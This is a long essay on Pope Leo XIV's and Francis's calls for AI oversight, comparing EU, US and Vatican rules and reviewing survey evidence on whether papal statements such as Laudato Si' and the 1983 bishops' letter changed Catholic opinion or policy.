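On 30 October 2026 Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles are already known and the "most urgent" challenge is to identify international institutions that can put them into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*). He wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for any harm. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life.

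The nearest thing to such an institution is the AI Office of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Companies have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

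If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents, then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble also mentions loss of control.

This is much closer to the independent oversight Leo asks for than anything the United Nations has, but it has gaps. The Act exempts systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes. It mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research may fall outside it. The EU has also postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets welfare benefits, until December 2027 at the earliest,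 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are too new for anyone to know how readily it will use them against a large American company.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

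An auditor working for a company under a voluntary accord can find the same fault as the AI Office's experts, but the company can then decide that the fault is tolerable and release the model anyway. Dropping the auditor would break the company's promise, but it would not be illegal.

### Who pays for the harm

In section 5 of his 2024 peace message, Francis wrote that when AI manipulates people's choices, its producers, its deployers and government authorities should all bear "a clear legal responsibility". At the October meeting, Leo warned that giving AI systems legal personhood, as some people want, could leave victims facing "a faceless entity" (Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*).

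Suppose a company registers its trading agent as a legal person, and the agent ruins a pensioner. She could sue the agent, but it might own nothing, and the company could deny that it owed the debt. Supporters of personhood can reply that the law already treats companies as persons, which usually helps victims because a company has assets they can claim. A law could similarly require an AI agent to carry insurance. That would compensate the pensioner but do little for Leo's other concern, that the people who made the decisions should answer for them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood.

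A revised EU directive on defective products, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, makes some compensation claims easier. It treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help a disabled man whose benefits a faulty system had stopped, because he has lost only money. He might have a claim under data protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people like him sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. This leaves the largest gap in decisions about jobs, credit and public services, the area popes have complained about most.

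### Data and pace

Leo's view that data are a shared good has some support in European law. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let people who use a connected machine obtain the data it produces and pass them on. A farmer can now give her tractor's readings to a rival adviser, whereas the manufacturer might previously have kept them. From March 2029, another EU law will let researchers apply to use most kinds of health records in a secure setting, and patients will have the right to opt out.

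Both laws deal with data from particular machines and services, and give the public little claim on the enormous datasets that AI companies use to train their models. The AI Act only requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

Existing law gives the least support to Leo's request for politics capable of slowing things down. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its market, but it cannot stop a company in California from training a larger one. The Council of Europe's convention comes a little closer. It obliges governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but lets them decide. The White House accord contains no limit on speed. Even the Holy See's diplomats sometimes soften the request. At the Global Dialogue, Balestrero said governance does not mean placing limits on AI "as obstacles for their own sake".

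### The Vatican as a lawmaker

The pope can also make law himself in Vatican City. Its governing commission issued a decree on AI that took effect on 1 January 2025. Vatican City State said the decree was a response to Francis's speech to the G7. The 13-page text contains general principles, rules for particular offices and bans, including one on discriminatory uses of AI.

The clearest rule concerns the courts, where only a magistrate may interpret the law, analyse the facts and evidence, or decide on a sentence, according to The Good Newsroom's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place* (2025). This is stricter than the EU AI Act, which allows judges to use AI for research on facts and law but classes that use as high-risk. It also creates an enforceable rule against Francis's example of a judge deferring to a computer's estimate. Read strictly, though, the rule could stop a magistrate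 from using software to sort thousands of bank records in a fraud case, even if he checked every record that mattered.

The decree provides for a commission to draft further laws, advise on new systems and report twice a year on how AI affects the state. The head of the city's government appoints and can replace its five members, who come from the legal, telecommunications and security offices (Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). They may do the work well, but the commission does not provide the independent oversight that Leo asks of others. An outside member, perhaps a judge from another country, would make it more independent.

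The decree also does not apply to the whole Roman Curia, the departments that govern the worldwide Church, according to CNA's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025). The papal commission that talks to AI leaders coordinates the Curia's AI policy instead, according to GMA News' *Pope Leo establishes new Vatican body that aims to coordinate AI discussions* (2026).

Vatican City planned to adopt laws in 2025 to put the principles into effect, but it does not appear to have published any by late 2026. It has fewer than a thousand residents, no parliament to persuade and no AI industry to lobby against the laws. If such a state struggles to turn principles into detailed law on time, larger ones will probably struggle more.

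### Why a global treaty is hard

Inspectors would need to be able to detect cheating. Training is the easiest stage to detect because it takes so much computing power. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, a laboratory with 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 29 days, while one with 100 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small computer rooms.

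This advantage weakens with time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a laboratory could build an equally capable model with an eighth as much, well under the threshold. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit more and more places. A trained model can also run on far fewer chips than its training required.

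Rivalry is a separate problem, which inspection may not solve. Suppose that for each of two governments it is worth 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that holds back while the other races gets 0. What matters is how much it is worth to race alone:

- **If racing alone is worth 4,** each government does better by racing whatever the other does. Proof that its rival has stopped only tells it that it can win, so the treaty needs a penalty as well as inspectors.
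- **If racing alone is worth 2,** each government prefers to hold back as long as it knows the other is doing so. Good inspection may then be enough.

A government that believes "whoever wins with AI wins", as Trump put it, thinks it is in the first situation. One that fears losing control of its own superintelligence may be in the second, because winning is worth much less if the superintelligence endangers the winner. Evidence about loss of control therefore affects both whether a treaty is possible and whether one is needed. This is a good reason for popes to discuss loss of control more than they have.

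Laws also take years to make. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and the Commission gained the power to fine the companies that make these models more than five years after the proposal. A treaty among 190 countries would normally take longer. Negotiators could agree on broad duties and let a technical committee update the numerical limits, as the EU lets the Commission change its threshold, but governments would then have to accept limits they had not seen when they signed.

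In paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo concedes that the treaty banning nuclear weapons risks remaining "largely symbolic". More than 70 states have joined it, but none of the nine that have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could easily have the same problem if the Holy See and dozens of small countries joined but the countries with most of the world's AI chips did not. An agreement between the United States and China alone would do more to prevent a catastrophe. But those two governments would have no reason to protect anyone else's workers, languages or data, so smaller countries would still need the wider treaty that Francis asked for.

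### Whether moral pressure has to come first

David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. He thinks that the world needs a voice of reason and justice to fill a "leadership vacuum" and that Leo's text updates and anchors existing norms on social justice and the laws of war.

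The case for starting with morality is strongest for agreements between countries. No world police force can arrest a government that breaks a treaty, so the treaty depends on governments that want to keep it or would be ashamed to be caught breaking it. They will not be ashamed unless enough people already think the forbidden act is wrong. A minister who accepts limits on a profitable industry also needs to explain to voters why.

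However, the EU adapted its ordinary product safety law, which already covered lifts and toys, without waiting for a moral movement. It negotiated the details with companies, campaigners and 27 governments. Leo's October speech also counts against the idea that morality must always come first, because if the principles are already known, more statements of principle will not supply what is missing.

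Moral pressure can take the place of law, because a company that signs a "morally binding" accord can tell legislators that it has met its obligations and that a statute is unnecessary. Religious leaders can make this less likely by asking for specific powers, such as an inspector's right to test a model before release, and by saying publicly that a voluntary promise does not meet the request.

### Three approaches compared

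| | Religious | Technical | Governmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of authority** | Scripture, tradition and office | Evidence that others can check | Constitutions, statutes and treaties |
| **What it can inspect** | Stated aims and effects on people | A model's behaviour and some of its inner workings | Whatever the law lets officials demand |
| **What it can compel** | Conduct within its own institutions | Nothing by itself | Disclosure, fines and withdrawal from sale |
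| **Speed** | Days for a speech, years for a major text | Days to months for a test | Usually years |
| **Whom it represents** | Its members, and often a claim to speak for the poor | Nobody by election, often an employer | Its own citizens, at best |
| **Typical failure** | Advice too general to act on | A precise answer to the wrong question | Late rules with exemptions for the powerful |

Authority matters most when somebody disagrees. A Hindu engineer has no reason to accept a claim just because a pope made it, but she can repeat a safety test to check its result. A government can require her to follow its rules without convincing her, as long as she works within its borders.

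Churches can observe more of AI's effects than people may realise. They run schools, clinics and parishes in nearly every country, so a priest in Manila may hear that call centres are replacing people with software before any statistician does. He cannot see how the software works, but outside researchers can, though for the most advanced models they usually need the company's permission, which it can withdraw. Researchers can only publish what they find and lack a bishop's power to forbid a chatbot in his own schools.

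No government, company safety team or pope represents everyone. A woman in Nairobi who labels training data for an American company cannot vote in US or EU elections, and the safety team that tests the finished model works for the company. She also did not choose the pope, who claims to speak for people like her.

The approaches also fail in different ways, so they work better together. The AI Office can give outside experts access that a company might refuse, and can act on what they find. But it cannot make them look for harms that the law leaves out, such as those from military AI, the use of AI that popes have condemned most often.

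## Whether religious statements change opinion or policy

A pope cannot make a parliament regulate military AI, so he has to persuade people. They might be ordinary believers, the clergy who preach to them, the companies that build AI, or the politicians who could regulate those companies. Persuading one group does not guarantee persuading another. Parishioners may fully agree with an encyclical and still re-elect a politician who votes against its recommendations. A senator may also quote an encyclical that no priest in her state has mentioned.

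Each effect needs its own evidence:

| Who might change | Good evidence of a change | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | The same people answer the same question differently afterwards, and similar people who missed the statement do not | Enthusiasm online, or a high opinion of the pope |
| Clergy | Sermons or columns on the subject become more common over several years | A bishop's press release |
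| Companies | A company changes a product or policy and can show that religious advice was the reason | An executive's visit to the Vatican |
| Lawmakers | A bill, vote or treaty text changes, and drafts or testimony explain why | A quotation in a speech |

Even Anthropic names no product or policy that it changed on religious leaders' advice, and nearly all the research concerns believers and clergy.

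### Reactions to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's encyclical attracted attention. *‘Love my woke pope’* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a meme account with more than 3 million followers posted a video about his call to disarm AI, captioned "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old comedian from Boston, said that people had been looking for a response to AI and that Leo was the first world leader she knew of to make an announcement on this scale. The article attributes the enthusiasm partly to a feeling that few other leaders take AI's effects seriously. If so, many of Leo's new admirers were already worried about AI and were pleased that somebody important agreed with them, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that he changed their minds.

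Many Americans were worried about AI before Leo wrote the encyclical. The Weirton Daily Times (2026) compared it with a poll that Elon University had released the previous September, in which more than half of American adults expected AI's effect on core human capacities over the next ten years to be more negative than positive. A survey taken in June 2026 with the same result would not show that he had influenced opinion.

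The largest survey of American Catholics from that time began on 26 May, the day after Leo presented the encyclical. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reported that 78% had a favourable view of him, down from 84% the previous summer. The drop was mostly among Republicans:

| US Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners, favourable | 84% | 72% |
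| Republicans and leaners, unfavourable | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats and leaners, favourable | 89% | 84% |
| Democrats and leaners, unfavourable | 2% | 5% |

AI is an unlikely reason for this, because the encyclical had been out for a week at most when people answered. In April, Leo had condemned war and blamed leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence", and Trump had called him weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy. The survey is still useful for judging Leo's influence, because people who dislike a messenger tend to discount what he says. It also found that 9% of Catholics had never heard of Leo, a year after his election.

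No published survey appears to have asked the same Catholics about AI before and after the encyclical. Such a survey would have to be large to detect a small change in opinion. SSRS's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) gives the Pew sample as 1,848 Catholics, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The margin for a difference between two separate samples of that size is about 4.5 points (3.2 × √2), so pollsters could easily miss a real shift of three points. Questioning the same people twice is more sensitive, and Pew could do this because its respondents belong to a standing panel.

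The question's wording would matter just as much. In March 2026 ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 people, 21% of them Catholic. Respondents ranked AI as more trustworthy than others on a list when asked who was most likely to lie to them. That does not contradict the Elon poll, since someone can trust a chatbot to tell the truth and still expect it to make people lonelier. But neither question would measure agreement with Leo very well. It would be better to ask about something he requested, such as whether governments should be able to slow AI development.

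### Catholic opinion after *Laudato Si'*

Researchers have studied *Laudato Si'*, Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment, much more closely. In it he called action on climate change a moral duty. The earliest poll, YouGov's *Pope's encyclical on climate change may have changed some minds* (2015), reported within a week that some Catholics, and even some Republicans, had moved towards accepting that human activity is changing the climate. The pollsters thought the encyclical had had about as much effect as a report on global temperatures by two US government agencies that January, but warned that the effect of the agencies' report had soon worn off.

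Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities had a better design. Commonweal reported that they questioned the same 905 people in late winter and again in October, after Francis had visited the United States. The share of Catholics who said global warming was happening rose from 64% to 74%, while the share of all Americans rose from 62% to 66%, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31% to 44%, Religion News Service (2015) reported.

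The ten-point rise among Catholics overstates what Francis could have done, because other Americans moved too. If a fifth of the panel was Catholic, roughly the share in the country, the rise among everyone else was about 2.5 points, leaving a difference of 7.5 points. That difference may understate his influence, since he may also have persuaded some non-Catholics. It is also uncertain, because a fifth of the panel would be only about 180 Catholics, and a net change of ten points among them is 18 people.

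The respondents gave Francis much less credit. Some 35% of Catholics said his position had influenced their views, most of them "a little" and only 6% "a lot". Half of Catholics said he had had no impact, and 4% thought their views had changed at all in the past year, according to the National Catholic Reporter. These answers are hard to reconcile with a ten-point rise. Perhaps people who went from "don't know" to "yes" did not feel they had changed their minds, or had forgotten what they said in the winter. George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015) claims only that Francis's teaching "contributed to" greater public engagement, which seems about right.

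Other events in 2015 may also have changed American opinion on climate change. Another national survey found a jump in the number of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming, and Brookings listed severe droughts as one cause alongside Francis. A Catholic farmer in California, for example, might have heard the pope's message and lost his crop to drought in the same summer.

### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

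A larger study, *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016), found no general rise in concern about climate change after the encyclical. It used telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, including an extra sample of Catholics. About half answered in the week before the encyclical came out and half in the two weeks after. Interviewers asked how serious climate change was, whether humans were causing it and what most scientists believed, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Only 29% of those interviewed after the release said they had heard about Francis issuing an encyclical on the subject.

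Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried about the climate than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. The same split appeared when interviewers asked whether climate change would hurt the poor most, which was one of Francis's main points. Catholics split in much the same way as everyone else.

Conservative Catholics were in an awkward position because the pope and their party disagreed about climate change. Before the encyclical, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were warming the planet. Many conservatives seem to have resolved the conflict by trusting the pope less on the issue. Those who knew of the encyclical rated him less credible on the moral duty to address climate change than those who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew of it rated him more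 credible.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, the lead author said that the encyclical had "backfired" with conservatives. The evidence is weaker than "backfired" suggests. People with strong views on the climate follow news about it, so they were more likely to hear of the encyclical. Their views would then explain their awareness, rather than result from it. Some of the people the researchers counted as aware had also answered before the encyclical was released, and had heard only that Francis was planning to write something.

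Li and colleagues checked this with 602 people they had interviewed before and after. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about the climate, though that group may be too small to reveal a small effect. The researchers again found that people adjusted the pope's credibility to fit their politics, but in this group conservative Catholics may have been more reluctant than other conservatives to lower their rating of him.

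The effects in the main study were also small, and political leaning mattered far more than Francis's encyclical. On a measure where 0 means no relationship, the link between political leaning and climate views was −0.32, and the additional political split among people who knew of the encyclical was −0.11.

The two research teams disagree less than they seem to, because they interviewed people at different times. Li and colleagues stopped interviewing on 2 July, when American commentators were still arguing about whether a pope should discuss science. The Yale and George Mason team interviewed people again in October, after a popular papal visit. The visit may have helped Francis's cause more than the encyclical did, although the dates alone cannot prove it.

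An experiment avoids the problem of who happens to hear the news, because the researchers decide who sees what. Jacobs's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict* describes one in which people who briefly saw a photograph of Francis were more inclined to regard climate change as a moral issue. This is better evidence of cause than any of the polls, but the effect is very modest. People who call climate change a moral issue just after seeing the photograph may not think so the next day, and may not vote differently.

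Over the longer run, Catholics have held much the same views on climate change as the American public. In early 2015, 71% of Catholics believed that the climate was changing, about the same as the general public. Eight years later, 57% called climate change a serious concern, the same as all American adults, and 49% of white Catholics did, according to America (2023). The questions differ, so the two figures don't show whether Catholic concern rose or fell. Either the encyclical had little lasting effect on Catholics or it moved everyone else equally, which is much less likely.

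### What clergy passed on

One reason may be that most Catholics never heard about *Laudato Si'* in church. Fewer than two in five churchgoing Catholics learned of it from their priest in the month after its release, according to the University of Chicago's *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical* (2015). The survey also found that 40% of all American Catholics knew of the encyclical and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, or about one American Catholic in eleven. Many more got the news from journalists, who reported the political quarrel over it.

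American bishops rarely wrote about climate change in their diocesan newspapers. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke examined 12,077 columns that bishops published there from June 2014 to June 2019. Newswise reported that 56 of the columns, fewer than one in 200, described climate change as real or under way. Of the 201 bishops in the study, 74% never mentioned it.

Bishops who mentioned climate change in their columns mostly avoided the politics of it. The researchers wrote in Religion News Service (2021) that 93 columns referred to climate change, but only nine named a policy such as the Paris Agreement. The bishops did raise other political issues. When they discussed *Laudato Si'*, they mentioned abortion as often as climate change, although Francis mentioned climate change 24 times in the encyclical and abortion once. The researchers suspected political conservatism but said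 that their findings did not prove it was the main cause. Some bishops who never wrote about the climate may also have preached about it, since a column is only one of the ways a bishop communicates.

Clergy can also agree with a teaching without speaking about it. Boston College's *Climate silence* describes a survey of 1,600 American religious leaders. Nearly 90% of the Christian leaders thought people were at least partly responsible for climate change, but roughly half of the religious leaders had never discussed it with their congregations. Pastors may expect an argument or want to use their limited sermon time for things they consider more important.

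The same could happen with AI. Many priests use chatbots and have opinions about them, but they may not explain why Leo wants independent oversight of AI companies. A researcher could find out using Danielsen and her colleagues' method, by counting mentions of AI in bishops' columns from 2024 onwards and checking whether they rose after May 2026. The columns would also show whether the bishops discussed regulation or only the danger of pupils cheating on their homework.

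### The bishops' letter of 1983

The American bishops had once been much more outspoken. In May 1983 they published *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter condemning the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and calling for cuts in nuclear and other weapons. Leo compares AI with nuclear arms, so the letter is in some ways a closer precedent than statements on the climate.

Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, found a "sharp but short-lived" reaction against military spending among American Catholics. He relied mainly on the General Social Survey, which questioned a fresh sample of Americans in most years. The survey asked about spending on "the military, armaments and defense" and did not mention nuclear weapons, the letter's main subject. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, had earlier used the same survey to report a 20% increase in opposition to weapons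 spending.

There is good reason to think the letter caused some of this change. It was greatest among Catholics with strong ties to their church, who had tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. News about missiles reached everybody, but committed Catholics had a special reason to listen to bishops. Catholic views on other kinds of government spending stayed much the same, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal generally.

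However, the result partly depends on the wording of one question. In 1984 the survey's organisers also tried versions that replaced the original wording, which mentioned "armaments", with "national defense" for some people and "strengthening national defense" for others. Two political scientists, Henry Kenski and William Lockwood, found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only with the original wording, and concluded that the two groups thought alike. Wald defended the original question as more precise. He may be right, but the effect cannot have been very deep if it disappeared when the wording changed.

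The shift in Catholic opinion after the letter did not last either. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5% more likely than Protestants to say the country spent too much on its military, about the same gap as before the letter. By 1987, only one in three Catholics had heard of the letter, according to U.S. Catholic.

Some Catholics may have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. Studies at the time found that knowing the bishops had written the letter made people neither more nor less likely to accept its message, which suggests that a pope's name may not persuade people either. The bishops may have mattered mainly because they got people talking about the arms race.

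Catholic support for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding weapons, was already strong. Gallup found support between 70% and 84% from 1982 to 1984, and a 1983 Notre Dame survey found 92%. The bishops were partly following Catholic opinion, and few Catholics were left to persuade.

Priests did little to spread the letter. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners learned of it from the pulpit. The bishops' national office sent out information but gave parishes no programme for discussing it. By 1989, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had heard clergy speak about abortion, homelessness or sexual behaviour.

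### When politicians quote the pope

American politicians have noticed the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In June, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reported that Catholic policy experts thought it was shaping discussion in Washington and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. By August, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026).

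None of this shows that the encyclical changed a law. The experts work on Catholic policy and have reason to hope the pope is being heard. Congress was also debating children's safety online well before Leo became pope. A politician who already wants a bill will gladly quote him, because the quotation may win over a Catholic colleague. Better evidence would be a legislator who opposed a bill, then changed sides and cited the encyclical as the reason, or a clause that appeared in a draft after Catholic lobbyists asked for it.

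Vatican City's AI decree, a response to Francis's G7 speech, is the clearest case of a papal statement leading to law, but the pope rules there. Elsewhere, twelve years of papal diplomacy on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty.

The older cases are no more conclusive. In May 2017 Francis gave President Trump a copy of *Laudato Si'*, and eight days later Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Governments had adopted that agreement six months after the encyclical appeared, but they had set the deadline in 2011, so the timing alone doesn't show that Francis influenced them. Wald mentions another scholar's suggestion that the 1983 letter helped persuade the Senate to ratify SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, but the Senate never ratified it.

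On 28 September 2026 Leo told reporters to take experts' fears seriously, and the next day Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. The timing does not show that Leo brought it about, since the companies' leaders had already called for restraint after the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Those events would also make it hard to attribute any change in opinion between spring and autumn polls to Leo's statements.

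Popes usually speak about a problem when people are already worried about it, so concern would often have risen anyway. To measure a statement's effect, a researcher needs a group that the statement did not reach, which is hard to find when the news covers the pope so widely. Comparing devout Catholics with other Catholics, as Wald did, is probably the best available substitute.

### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

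The split over *Laudato Si'* depended on Americans already having a party position on the climate. They don't yet divide by party on AI in the same way. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical supporter of Trump, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while Trump calls fears of it a hoax. A Catholic Republican may not yet feel disloyal to his party for agreeing that governments should be able to slow AI down. If so, Leo has a better chance of persuading him than Francis had on the climate.

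This advantage may not last. Trump's remarks give Republicans a position to unite around, and the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view of Leo had already more than tripled by June. If the climate study is a guide, many of them will keep the party's view of AI and decide that Leo should stick to religion. Something similar happened in the 2004 presidential election, when bishops warned Catholics against candidates whose policies contradicted Church teaching. The warnings were aimed mainly at John Kerry, but in a survey of 493 Catholics, Hofstetter, Ayers and Perry found that liberals who had come across them were more likely to support him, while conservatives who had come across them were more likely to support George W. Bush.

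Lightly held opinions are easier to change, but they can also revert more easily. They depend more on how a pollster words the question, so early poll results on AI will be less reliable than the climate polls were.

All these studies are American, and most Catholics live elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that 73% of people in Panama think religious leaders should have at least some influence on politics, compared with 38% to 45% in the United States. Leo may therefore be more persuasive in Latin America or the Philippines. Governments there could draw on public support to back a treaty, though they have little control over the companies that build the most advanced models.

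The 1983 letter is the more hopeful precedent for Leo because it changed opinion on war and weapons among the Catholics closest to the Church. But the effect disappeared in about two years. If support for Leo's position on military AI faded as quickly, it would be gone before the experts in Geneva finish their work on autonomous weapons in late 2028. Leo has an advantage over the American bishops because he can return to the subject every 1 January, as he will in his 2027 message. Whether Catholics hear about that message in church will depend largely on their priests.
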